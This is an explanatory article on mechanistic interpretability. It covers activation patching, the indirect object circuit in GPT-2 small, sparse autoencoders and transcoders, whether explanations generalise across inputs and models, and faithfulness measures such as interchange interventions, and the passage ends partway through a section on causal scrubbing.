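# How to test whether an explanation of a neural network generalises, and how to measure its precision

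## What a mechanistic explanation is and how one is found

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine learning that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Engineers design the training procedure but do not write down what the network learns, and training produces a very large collection of numbers without an explanation of what they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts the mechanistic approach with behavioural study, which treats the network as a black box and records only which outputs follow from which inputs. A mechanistic explanation is a claim about which internal parts of a model produce a stated behaviour, and how. A method here is a procedure that takes a model and some data and returns such a claim.

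### The parts of a transformer

Training sets a network's weights, which then stay fixed. For each input, the network uses these weights in a series of multiplications and additions to compute its activations, which are numbers that differ from one input to the next. Most modern language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

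The usual picture of what happens in between comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

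Here $h_0$ is the vector for the original token, and the other terms are the contributions of the attention and MLP blocks up to that depth. The architecture is appealing to study because a researcher can split this sum into its contributions and examine each one separately.

An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information from one token position to another. Each head compares a "query" vector at the receiving position with a "key" vector at every position available to it, and how well they match determines how much weight each position gets. The head then copies a transformed version of each position's content (the "value") to the receiving position, in proportion to those weights. It calculates the weights and the values separately. An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position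 by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are its neurons. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

### Ablation and patching

Inspecting activations can show that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. To test this, researchers change the activity of a part of the network and observe the output.

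Ablation replaces the activity in part of a network with something uninformative. The simplest version sets the activity to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may depend on receiving the usual average. Mean ablation substitutes the average over a reference set of inputs. Patching inserts activity recorded on a different input, and is also known as resample ablation when the inserted activity is meant to disrupt the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation in place of the original and checks whether the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each part shows where information about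 the landmark affects the answer. Both prompts are English statements about a location, so the swap preserves those properties, whereas zeroing the same activation would disturb everything it carries.

The direction of the swap also matters. Pasting corrupted activity into a normal run ("noising") tests whether a part is necessary for the behaviour, and pasting normal activity into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Suppose part C produces the right answer only when parts A and B both supply the right input. Noising any of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising finds them all. Denoising A or B alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C. If C needs just one of A and B, noising finds only C and denoising finds all three.

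### A circuit in GPT-2 small

If the whole model is a graph, with parts as nodes and the flow of information as edges, a circuit is a subgraph said to carry out some behaviour. A much-studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. The team generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, the model preferred the correct name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the correct name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average. The team used this logit difference as the score in nearly all the experiments.

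A person could solve the task in three steps: find the names, remove any that appears twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 attention heads, in seven groups, carry out roughly the same steps.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
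| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and so also signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", pick up that signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | At "to", lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are disabled |

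They found these groups by working backwards from the output with a refinement of patching they called path patching. While ordinary patching alters everything downstream of a head, path patching alters the head's output only along a chosen route, such as straight to the logits, and holds the other heads at their original values. This separates the head's direct effect from its effects through other heads. They took the substitute activity from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and there was no right answer.

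Patching the direct route from each head to the logits at the final position picked out a handful of heads in the last layers. Patching three of them caused a large drop in the logit difference, and Wang and colleagues called these three the name movers. On average, the name movers placed 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To test whether they copy names in general, the team took the model's internal vector for a name, passed it through a head's value and output matrices alone, and checked whether the same name appeared among the top five logits. It did more than 95% of the time for each name mover, against less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads closely resembled the name movers but had the opposite effect, so patching them raised the logit difference. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads soften the penalty for confident mistakes.

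Something still had to direct the name movers' attention to "Mary" and away from "John". When Wang and colleagues patched the routes into the name movers' queries, four heads in the middle layers stood out. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John", so they were called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. These heads seemed to carry two kinds of information: which name was repeated, and where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs from sentences where one or both had been reversed. Reversing the identity of the name cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing the position cut it to −0.99. Reversing both cut it to −3.16, so the model now favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". They then traced the inputs of the S-inhibition heads back to the duplicate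 token and induction heads, and those of the induction heads back to the previous token heads.

The team found one group of heads by accident when, as a check, it disabled all three name movers together. It expected the model to fail at the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because this other group had taken over the copying. A search that tested heads only in the intact model would have missed most of this redundancy.

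Wang and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their account. They did not analyse the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together destroyed the model's ability to do the task. They also skipped, for lack of time, some checks on the weights of the duplicate token and induction heads, and they could not explain the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads.

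### Features and replacement models

Whole attention heads are coarse units, since the same head may serve unrelated functions on other text. Single MLP neurons are finer units, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts with no evident connection. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks represent each concept as a direction in activation space and fit in more concepts than they have dimensions by letting these directions overlap. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that they take to represent something.

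Sparse autoencoders are one tool for finding them. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, a small auxiliary network receives an activation vector $x$, converts it into a longer list of coefficients $c$, and rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x}$ from those coefficients. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$$

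so the copy has to be accurate while most coefficients stay at zero. Each coefficient belongs to one feature. One feature that Cunningham and colleagues examined was active mostly on apostrophes, and deleting it chiefly lowered the logit of a following "s". They also tried patching features on sentences like the Mary and John one, and needed fewer patches for the same change in output than with principal components, a standard statistical way of splitting data into directions.

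A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in the network. It does not describe the computation that leads from one point to the next, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give a good illustration of why this matters. Patching on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames switches on some later feature. Would English surnames switch it on as well? Are there inputs where the Polish feature is active and the later one is not? One prompt cannot settle either question. Their alternative, the transcoder, takes the input of an MLP and learns to predict its output through a wide layer of sparse features. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same position is then a product:

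$$\text{activation of the earlier feature} \times (\text{its output direction} \cdot \text{the later feature's input direction})$$

Only the activation depends on the prompt. The factor in brackets comes from the transcoders' weights and is the same for every input, so it describes a general connection between parts of the transcoders. That connection applies to the original MLPs only to the extent that the transcoders imitate them well. Transcoders have since become large. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses one per layer, each with 163,840 hidden units, and keeps the language model frozen while they train.

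Replacing the original components with such imitations gives a replacement model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers as well as their own. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, which were limited to those that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, they added correction terms for the remaining error and froze the attention patterns, which guarantees that the outputs match exactly. They then drew an attribution graph showing which features influenced which on that prompt. The two models may still reach the same output by different mechanisms, as the researchers acknowledge, so they perturbed features and compared the effects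 with the graph. They reported general qualitative agreement, with some deviations.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Circuits of heads and graphs of features look quite different, but both are used to make the same kind of claim, a mechanistic explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines such an explanation as model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

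A model-level explanation concerns the neural network, which turns text into probabilities for the next token, and not the surrounding software that samples words, calls tools or assembles prompts. An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network. The three-step recipe for the Mary and John sentence predicts the answer, but it is not ontic by itself because it doesn't identify anything in GPT-2 small that follows the recipe. The circuit identifies those parts. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces a continuous chain from cause to effect, so it can't explain a part by a correlation, by its purpose or by a general law. The circuit is incomplete in this respect because the MLPs are unexplored. An explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. The claim about the S-inhibition heads is falsifiable because it would have been seriously undermined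 if the model had still preferred "Mary" after both signals were reversed.

### The problem of self-chosen tests

The researcher who proposes an explanation usually also chooses how to test it. Wang and colleagues chose the templates, the logit difference as the score, and the three-name sentences that supplied the substitute activity. They gave sensible reasons for these choices, but other sensible choices can lead to different conclusions, as Heimersheim and Nanda show for the same task. Replacing the names while keeping the pattern of repetition reveals where the model represents the names themselves, whereas changing one name so that nothing repeats reveals the parts that depend on repetition. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared several scores and ways of corrupting the prompt, and found that the choice could change the interpretation. Hu,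 Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, conclude that the measurement choices are part of the evidence. They add that an intervention can prove that a part matters and still leave several accounts of what it does possible.

The standard of success is just as local. As Barez and colleagues describe it, work on circuits of this kind defines a capability by a dataset of prompts, and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. The circuit for indirect objects did well by this measure, but the test sentences came from the same templates that had guided the search. The examples used to find an explanation are its discovery set, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results are not evidence about behaviour on other prompts. An explanation can score well and still fail on different sentences. It can also score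 well while being so loose that hardly any result could count against it. Few of the experiments above could have refuted the claim that "some late heads help to choose the name", whereas several could have refuted the claim that three particular heads copy whichever name the S-inhibition heads have not suppressed.

We therefore need to ask whether a mechanistic explanation holds beyond the cases used to find it, and how precisely it predicts what the network will and will not do.

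## What it means for an explanation or a method to generalise

An explanation can generalise in several ways, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for identifying indirect objects might hold for other sentences from the same 15 templates, for sentences built quite differently, or for other models. Their patching procedure might also work on another model and task, even if it returned a completely different circuit there.

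### The claims and their notation

A method $A$ takes a model $M$ and a discovery set $D$ and returns an explanation $E = A(M, D)$. The score $s(E, M, x)$ measures how well $E$ accounts for what $M$ does on an input $x$, and $s(E, M, P)$ is the average score over inputs from a distribution $P$. An explanation passes if its score reaches a threshold $\tau$.

| Claim | Statement |
|---|---|
| $E$ fits the discovery set | $s(E, M, D) \geq \tau$ |
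| $E$ holds for new inputs of the same kind | $s(E, M, P) \geq \tau$, where $P$ is the distribution that $D$ came from |
| $E$ holds for inputs of a new kind | For every $Q$ in $\mathcal{Q}$, $s(E, M, Q) \geq \tau$, where $\mathcal{Q}$ is a stated set of distributions unlike $P$ |
| $E$ holds for other models | For every $M'$ in a stated set $\mathcal{M}$, $s(E_{M'}, M', P) \geq \tau$, where $E_{M'}$ is $E$ restated in terms of the parts of $M'$ |
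| $A$ generalises | For most pairs $(M', D')$ in a stated population, $s(A(M', D'), M', P') \geq \tau$, where $P'$ is the distribution that $D'$ came from |

These scores are averages. If each input either passes or fails, an average of 0.9 means the explanation fails on a tenth of the inputs. The stronger claim that $s(E, M, x) \geq \tau$ for every $x$ in some region needs a proof or another kind of guarantee, because no sample can establish it.

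A claim that an explanation holds in other models also needs a rule for restating it in terms of their components. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. There is no reason to expect the first head of layer 3 to do the same job in two models, even if they share an architecture and training data. Researchers therefore have to decide how to match heads in the new model to those in the old one before they see the results. If they can choose freely afterwards, they may well find some set of heads that fits the explanation.

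An explanation generalises when the same account holds for other models, but a method can generalise even if it gives a different account of each model. Either can happen without the other. A method might return a correct but unrelated circuit for every model, and a researcher might discover a widely shared mechanism through hand analysis that nobody could repeat on a different task. Trott considers the objection that automated methods will make transfer between models unimportant, since researchers could analyse each new model from scratch. Trott replies that they would still need a theory of which models resemble each other, and in what respects, to make sense of the results.

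### Scope and three hard cases

The scope of an explanation is the set of inputs and models for which someone claims it holds. Three cases show why scope matters.

The first case is a lookup table. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained a small network to combine permutations and found that it first formed circuits that memorised the training examples, and only later formed a circuit that worked in general. They tracked the two separately by measuring the network's error with only the general algorithm's contribution left in, and again with that contribution removed. Suppose training stopped while the network still relied on memory. A list of the stored answers that a researcher recovered from $D$ would be entirely correct, but it would not cover any other input. An explanation can still generalise when the model does not. The claim that the network stores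 its training answers and has no rule for anything else would extend to new inputs, because it predicts that the network will fail on them.

Suppose instead that a model adds numbers below 1,000 with one circuit and larger numbers with another, and that $D$ contains only small numbers. A perfectly accurate explanation of the small-number circuit will score badly on large numbers. It still describes that circuit correctly, and the mistake is to apply it to large numbers. Testing more small numbers would not expose the mistake, because a model that switches circuits and one that doesn't could process small numbers identically. Evidence from $P$ supports a claim about $\mathcal{Q}$ only if we also assume that the model uses the same mechanism on both.

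Researchers often don't state the scope of an explanation. If a researcher says only that certain heads move names, a defender can dismiss any failure as outside the intended scope, while a critic can count it as a refutation. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that researchers also choose a scope without noticing. When they average results over random seeds, which set a network's starting weights, they treat whatever is specific to one seed as noise rather than something to explain. Many papers also make claims about "language models" after studying models trained mostly on English.

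In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the method had established. In one common pattern, papers stated a finding from a single distribution as if it held more broadly. The count depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" as causal claims, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that some of these verbs may just be conventions of the field.

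### The causal argument for transfer

Joshi and colleagues argue from four premises that researchers can use causal inference, but not correlation alone, to determine when to expect a finding to transfer.

The starting premise is that claims about mechanisms are causal claims, and that stronger causal claims need stronger evidence. Joshi and colleagues use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. Let $y$ record whether the model refuses and let $h$ be its activations at some layer. An association means that the activations help to predict refusal:

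$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

An intervention sets the activations to some value $\tilde{h}$ and checks whether refusals become more or less common:

$$p(y \mid \text{do}(h := \tilde{h})) \neq p(y)$$

A counterfactual concerns one particular prompt. Given that the model complied with it, would a certain change to the activations have made it refuse?

Some uses of interpretability don't need a causal claim. Someone who wants an alarm for refusals may need only a good predictor. Nanda and colleagues (2025) take a related position, judging interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues respond that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the task but fail at the real goal. This reply is strong when the alarm has to work on unfamiliar prompts, but weaker when it will only be used on the kind of prompt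 it was built on.

Researchers can test a counterfactual in a neural network by running the same prompt with and without a change, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Joshi and colleagues maintain that researchers must still state what stays fixed. In GPT-2 small, for instance, the effect of disabling the name movers may depend on whether the backup heads are free to respond or are held at their original activity.

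The next assumption is that an association can appear without the causal link that people infer from it, and can disappear when the inputs change. For example, an earlier layer might detect some other property of the prompt and affect both $h$ and the refusal. Then $h$ predicts refusal only while the two effects occur together. Changing $h$ directly would show that it has no effect on refusal.

An association can hold on every input, though, if the weights guarantee that two activations always rise together. Interventions can also mislead. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeats a set of interventions that an earlier team had used to support its explanation of some small networks, but on a network known not to fit that explanation. The results still appear to support it. An intervention that works on one set of prompts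 may also fail on others. Joshi and colleagues themselves cite model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt.

For this reason they add a premise about identifiability, which requires the evidence to rule out every alternative that would give a different answer to the question. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its input doesn't meet this requirement, because mixing its hidden coordinates in any reversible way and adjusting the decoder to undo the mixing leaves the error unchanged. A coordinate that stands for speech in one solution may be a blend of speech and music in another with the same error. The sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder narrows the choice but doesn't guarantee a unique solution. More varied data can help, but if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method cannot separate them.

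Guarantees of identifiability depend on assumptions about how the data arose, and nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check the results against. Joshi and colleagues accept this, and suggest that researchers ask what a representation allows them to do instead of whether it recovers the true concepts. They also accept that some tasks require identifying more than others. Steering a model may require identifying only the right group of dimensions, whereas editing a piece of knowledge may require identifying the individual ones. Transfer may require even less, because researchers don't need to know which explanation is correct if all those that haven't been ruled out make the same predictions about the new inputs.

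The last premise is that an identified effect carries over to a new setting if the conditions it depends on also hold there. Researchers can work out what those conditions are using the theory of transportability, a branch of causal inference, but to apply it they need to know which conditions have changed. In the example of the model that adds numbers, even a complete causal account of the small-number circuit explains how the model adds large numbers only if the same circuit handles them, which is what the researcher wants to find out. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question whether researchers can use transportability criteria to predict, before editing a model, which prompts the edit should affect.

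Causal evidence rules out some of the reasons an explanation might fail to transfer, and stating the assumptions shows where it could still fail, but neither replaces a test on new inputs. Biderman and colleagues recommend inputs that preserve the proposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that might have produced the same result.

### The same algorithm in different networks

Researchers must decide what counts as the same circuit before they ask whether a circuit recurs in another model. Trott proposes five ways in which two circuits might correspond: their parts might perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. Trott regards only the shared function as probably necessary, and uses the other four to further describe how alike two circuits are.

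Chughtai and colleagues looked for a shared function in networks trained on group composition. A group is a set of elements with a suitable rule for combining any two of them into a third, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two means doing one after the other. A representation assigns each element $g$ a matrix $\rho(g)$, in such a way that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks convert the inputs $a$ and $b$ into matrices, multiply them, and score each possible answer $c$ by

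$$\text{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

The trace, written tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest when $c$ is the correct answer, because the product is then the identity matrix.

Chughtai and colleagues reported this algorithm in two architectures and seven groups, with four seeds each. However, a group usually has several basic representations that a network could learn. Across 50 seeds on the five-object group, the networks learned different representations and different numbers of them. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that networks share general principles. Under strong universality, networks would also share the specific features and circuits.

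Wu and colleagues later argued that this account was incomplete because it did not explain how the network multiplies the matrices. They worked out a more detailed explanation and checked it on 100 networks trained on the same group from different random starting points. By inspecting the weights, they found that 45 departed from it. All the networks they examined still fit the looser description, because they had the property that Chughtai and colleagues had observed in individual neurons. An explanation may therefore hold for more models partly because it claims less about each of them.

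Modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, led to a longer dispute. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add numbers modulo 59 and described two algorithms. Both place the numbers around a circle. The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs, while the pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between them and works out which slice of the circle it falls in. For inputs $a$ and $b$, they give a possible answer $c$ these logits, where $w$ sets the spacing of the numbers:

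$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in a network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. A network with ordinary learned attention seemed closer to using the clock algorithm. When the researchers varied the strength of the learned attention, the networks switched sharply from one algorithm to the other, at a point that depended on their width.

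The constant-attention network compensated for the pizza algorithm's weakness by using several circles. It scored only 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. The difference between the inputs determined which circles could give a reliable answer, so an explanation based on a single circle would have worked for some pairs and failed completely for others.

Two follow-ups dispute that the networks learn different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are both versions of a more abstract procedure. In this procedure, each neuron responds to candidate answers that are close together on its own circle, and combining circles with different spacings singles out the right answer. They compare this to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with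 different data structures. Their theory predicts that the number of different spacings a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this pattern in both types of transformer and in plain MLPs.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and conclude that the clock does not arise naturally in these networks. They studied all neurons that share a spacing as one group. In a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to each group, and both groups formed the same disc. The pattern of neuron activity was also nearly identical across hundreds of newly trained networks of the two types. Zhong and colleagues had distinguished the networks mainly by their logits and gradients, so the two teams were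 partly comparing different things.

Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on the level of description. "It adds the inputs modulo 59" is true of any network that does the task perfectly, but it doesn't explain how the network works. The account from McCracken and colleagues is more informative because it would have been wrong if the number of spacings had grown faster than they predicted.

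### Language models across training and scale

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examined whether an algorithm can stay the same when the parts that carry it out change. The paper tracked circuits over 300 billion training tokens in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. One of the tasks was the indirect object task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small.

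Individual attention heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. In a task that involves completing a later year, the main head for finding the next item in a sequence lost that behaviour towards the end of training, just as another head developed it. The model's performance remained stable throughout.

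To test whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues worked out the indirect object circuit at the end of training and divided it into three steps. At each earlier checkpoint, they disabled the heads responsible for a step and measured the effect as a share of the effect of disabling every head that could have contributed to that step. These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly determine the answer. They changed little once the circuit had formed, and were also high in larger models. This is good evidence that the main steps persist, because a shift to a different mechanism should have reduced the shares. But with a share of 50%, other heads could still contribute substantially.

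The circuits also differed between models. Unlike the larger models, the 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate token heads. Heads that suppress repeated words hurt performance in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied only one model family and simple tasks, and that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Hu and colleagues cite this study and Merullo and colleagues (2024) as evidence that algorithms can also remain fairly consistent across tasks while their components change.

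Trott's own experiment used nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, to separate the effects of chance and scale. Trott looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. These emerged after roughly 2 billion tokens in all four sizes, and their development over training was almost the same from seed to seed, with an average correlation of 0.99. Between models of different sizes the correlation was still 0.95, although the heads emerged slightly earlier and more strongly in larger models. Their location was less predictable. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so the experiment does not yet show that their function also recurs.

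Biderman and colleagues conclude from such results that a claim about one numbered neuron is usually too specific, since another training run may not reproduce that detail. They also warn that a more abstract description does not always generalise. In some of the studies they review, even the high-level mechanism varied between networks, and networks with different mechanisms behaved differently on edge cases.

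## Faithfulness and how interventions measure it

The score $s(E, M, x)$ can stand for many measurements. Work on circuits mostly measures faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the computation the model performs. Researchers can't compare the explanation with the computation directly, because they would already have to know the computation. Instead, they intervene on the model and check whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should if the explanation is right.

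### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness was one of three criteria that Wang and colleagues applied to their circuit in GPT-2 small. They ran the circuit $C$ alone by mean-ablating every attention head outside it, and measured $F(C)$, the average logit difference between the two names. They call a circuit faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, where $M$ is the whole model. $F(M)$ was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

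They averaged the substitute activity over three-name sentences, separately for each template. Averaging over ordinary task sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, because all of those sentences repeat one. Mean ablation still preserves whatever is constant across the three-name sentences, including any signal that a name should come next. The 87% therefore measures how well the circuit chooses between two names, not how well it completes the sentence from scratch.

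A faithful circuit can still leave out much of the mechanism. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and either one is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. The completeness criterion catches this by removing the same parts $K$ from the circuit and from the model. For every $K \subseteq C$, the incompleteness score should be small:

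$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If $K$ is the entire circuit that the researcher found, removing $K$ leaves nothing of the explanation, but the model still works using the other copy, so the score is large.

Wang and colleagues could not test every subset, so they tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, which gave small scores. They also ran a greedy search that built up $K$ one node at a time to maximise the discrepancy. It found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several groups and usually had no obvious interpretation. The circuit therefore fails the criterion, which must hold for every subset.

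Minimality requires every node $v$ in the circuit to make a difference, at least after the removal of some other set $K$:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Each node changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. This test is lenient because the researchers could choose a different $K$ for each node and some of the effects were small.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup or negative name mover heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Leaving out the negative heads may partly explain this, since they lower the logit difference. Tests on random subsets and whole groups of heads revealed incompleteness more easily in the simpler circuit than in the full one, but the greedy search found similarly large failures in both. Choosing by faithfulness alone would have favoured the simpler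 circuit, even though it leaves out more of the mechanism.

### Loss recovered

Researchers often convert the effect of an intervention into a percentage. If $L$ is the loss, a measure of error, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{test}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{test}}$ is the loss during the intervention, and $L_{\text{baseline}}$ is the loss assigned to an explanation that explains nothing.

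The choice of baseline can change the result completely. Suppose a classifier gives the correct one of two equally common labels a probability of 0.9997. Its loss, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is 0.0003. Now suppose an intervention raises the loss to 0.6. One possible baseline comes from shuffling the correct labels. Half of the classifier's confident answers become wrong, each at a cost of about 8.1, so the average loss is about 4.06 and the explanation recovers

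$$\frac{4.06 - 0.6}{4.06 - 0.0003} \approx 85\%$$

Another baseline is a guesser that gives each label a probability of one half, which has a loss of 0.69. The same explanation recovers only 13% against that baseline.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) uses shuffled labels, on the grounds that someone who knew nothing about the model would have no reason to expect its confident answers to be linked to its inputs. But a hypothesis then gets most of its score from removing confident mistakes, even if it barely beats an uninformed guess. The percentage can also exceed 100% or fall below zero, so it is not literally the share of the behaviour that the hypothesis explains.

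### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests what a part of a circuit represents, whereas ablation tests whether the parts outside the circuit matter. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Wu and colleagues write the explanation as a small algorithm and match each of its variables to particular neurons. They run the network on a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, copy the matched neurons' activity from the source run into the base run, and let the base run finish. They then make the equivalent swap in the algorithm. If the outputs agree for every ordered pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

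Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of pairs that agree. For an algorithm $H$, a network $N$ and a variable $V$ matched to neurons $\Pi(V)$, it is

$$\frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,s \in X} \mathbf{1}\left[H_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) = N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow \Pi(V)(s)}(b)\right]$$

The subscripts mean that the variable or neurons take the values they had on $s$.

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which behaviour and internal structure come apart. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

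$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1$. Only the input (1, 1) passes this threshold, with a sum of 1.05, so the network is always right. A natural explanation is that $h_1$ stores the first input and $h_2$ the second. If we swap $h_1$ with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the explanation predicts "true", because both stored values are now 1. The network's sum is $0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95$, so it outputs "false". Across both variables and all 16 ordered pairs, the network's output differs from the explanation's prediction in 6 of the 32 swaps, which gives an accuracy of 81.25%. The explanation omits the small contribution that each neuron receives from the other input, which the network needs to pass the threshold.

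Perfect accuracy over all pairs rules out any disagreement of this kind for the chosen variable, neurons and inputs. It doesn't rule out failures when several variables change together, unless researchers test those swaps too, and another algorithm might also pass. Most networks have too many possible inputs to test every pair, so researchers test a sample. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this accuracy as its measure of faithfulness, but points out that the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate. The theory also needs a limit on how complicated the mapping between neurons and variables can be, because an unrestricted mapping makes the test trivial.

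### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing replaces as much of the model's activity as a hypothesis permits, all at once. The hypothesis consists of a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a correspondence between their nodes. In Redwood Research's example, the input contains three numbers. Under the hypothesis, node A detects whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second, node D combines their results to detect whether either number is greater than 3, and node C and the third number don't matter.

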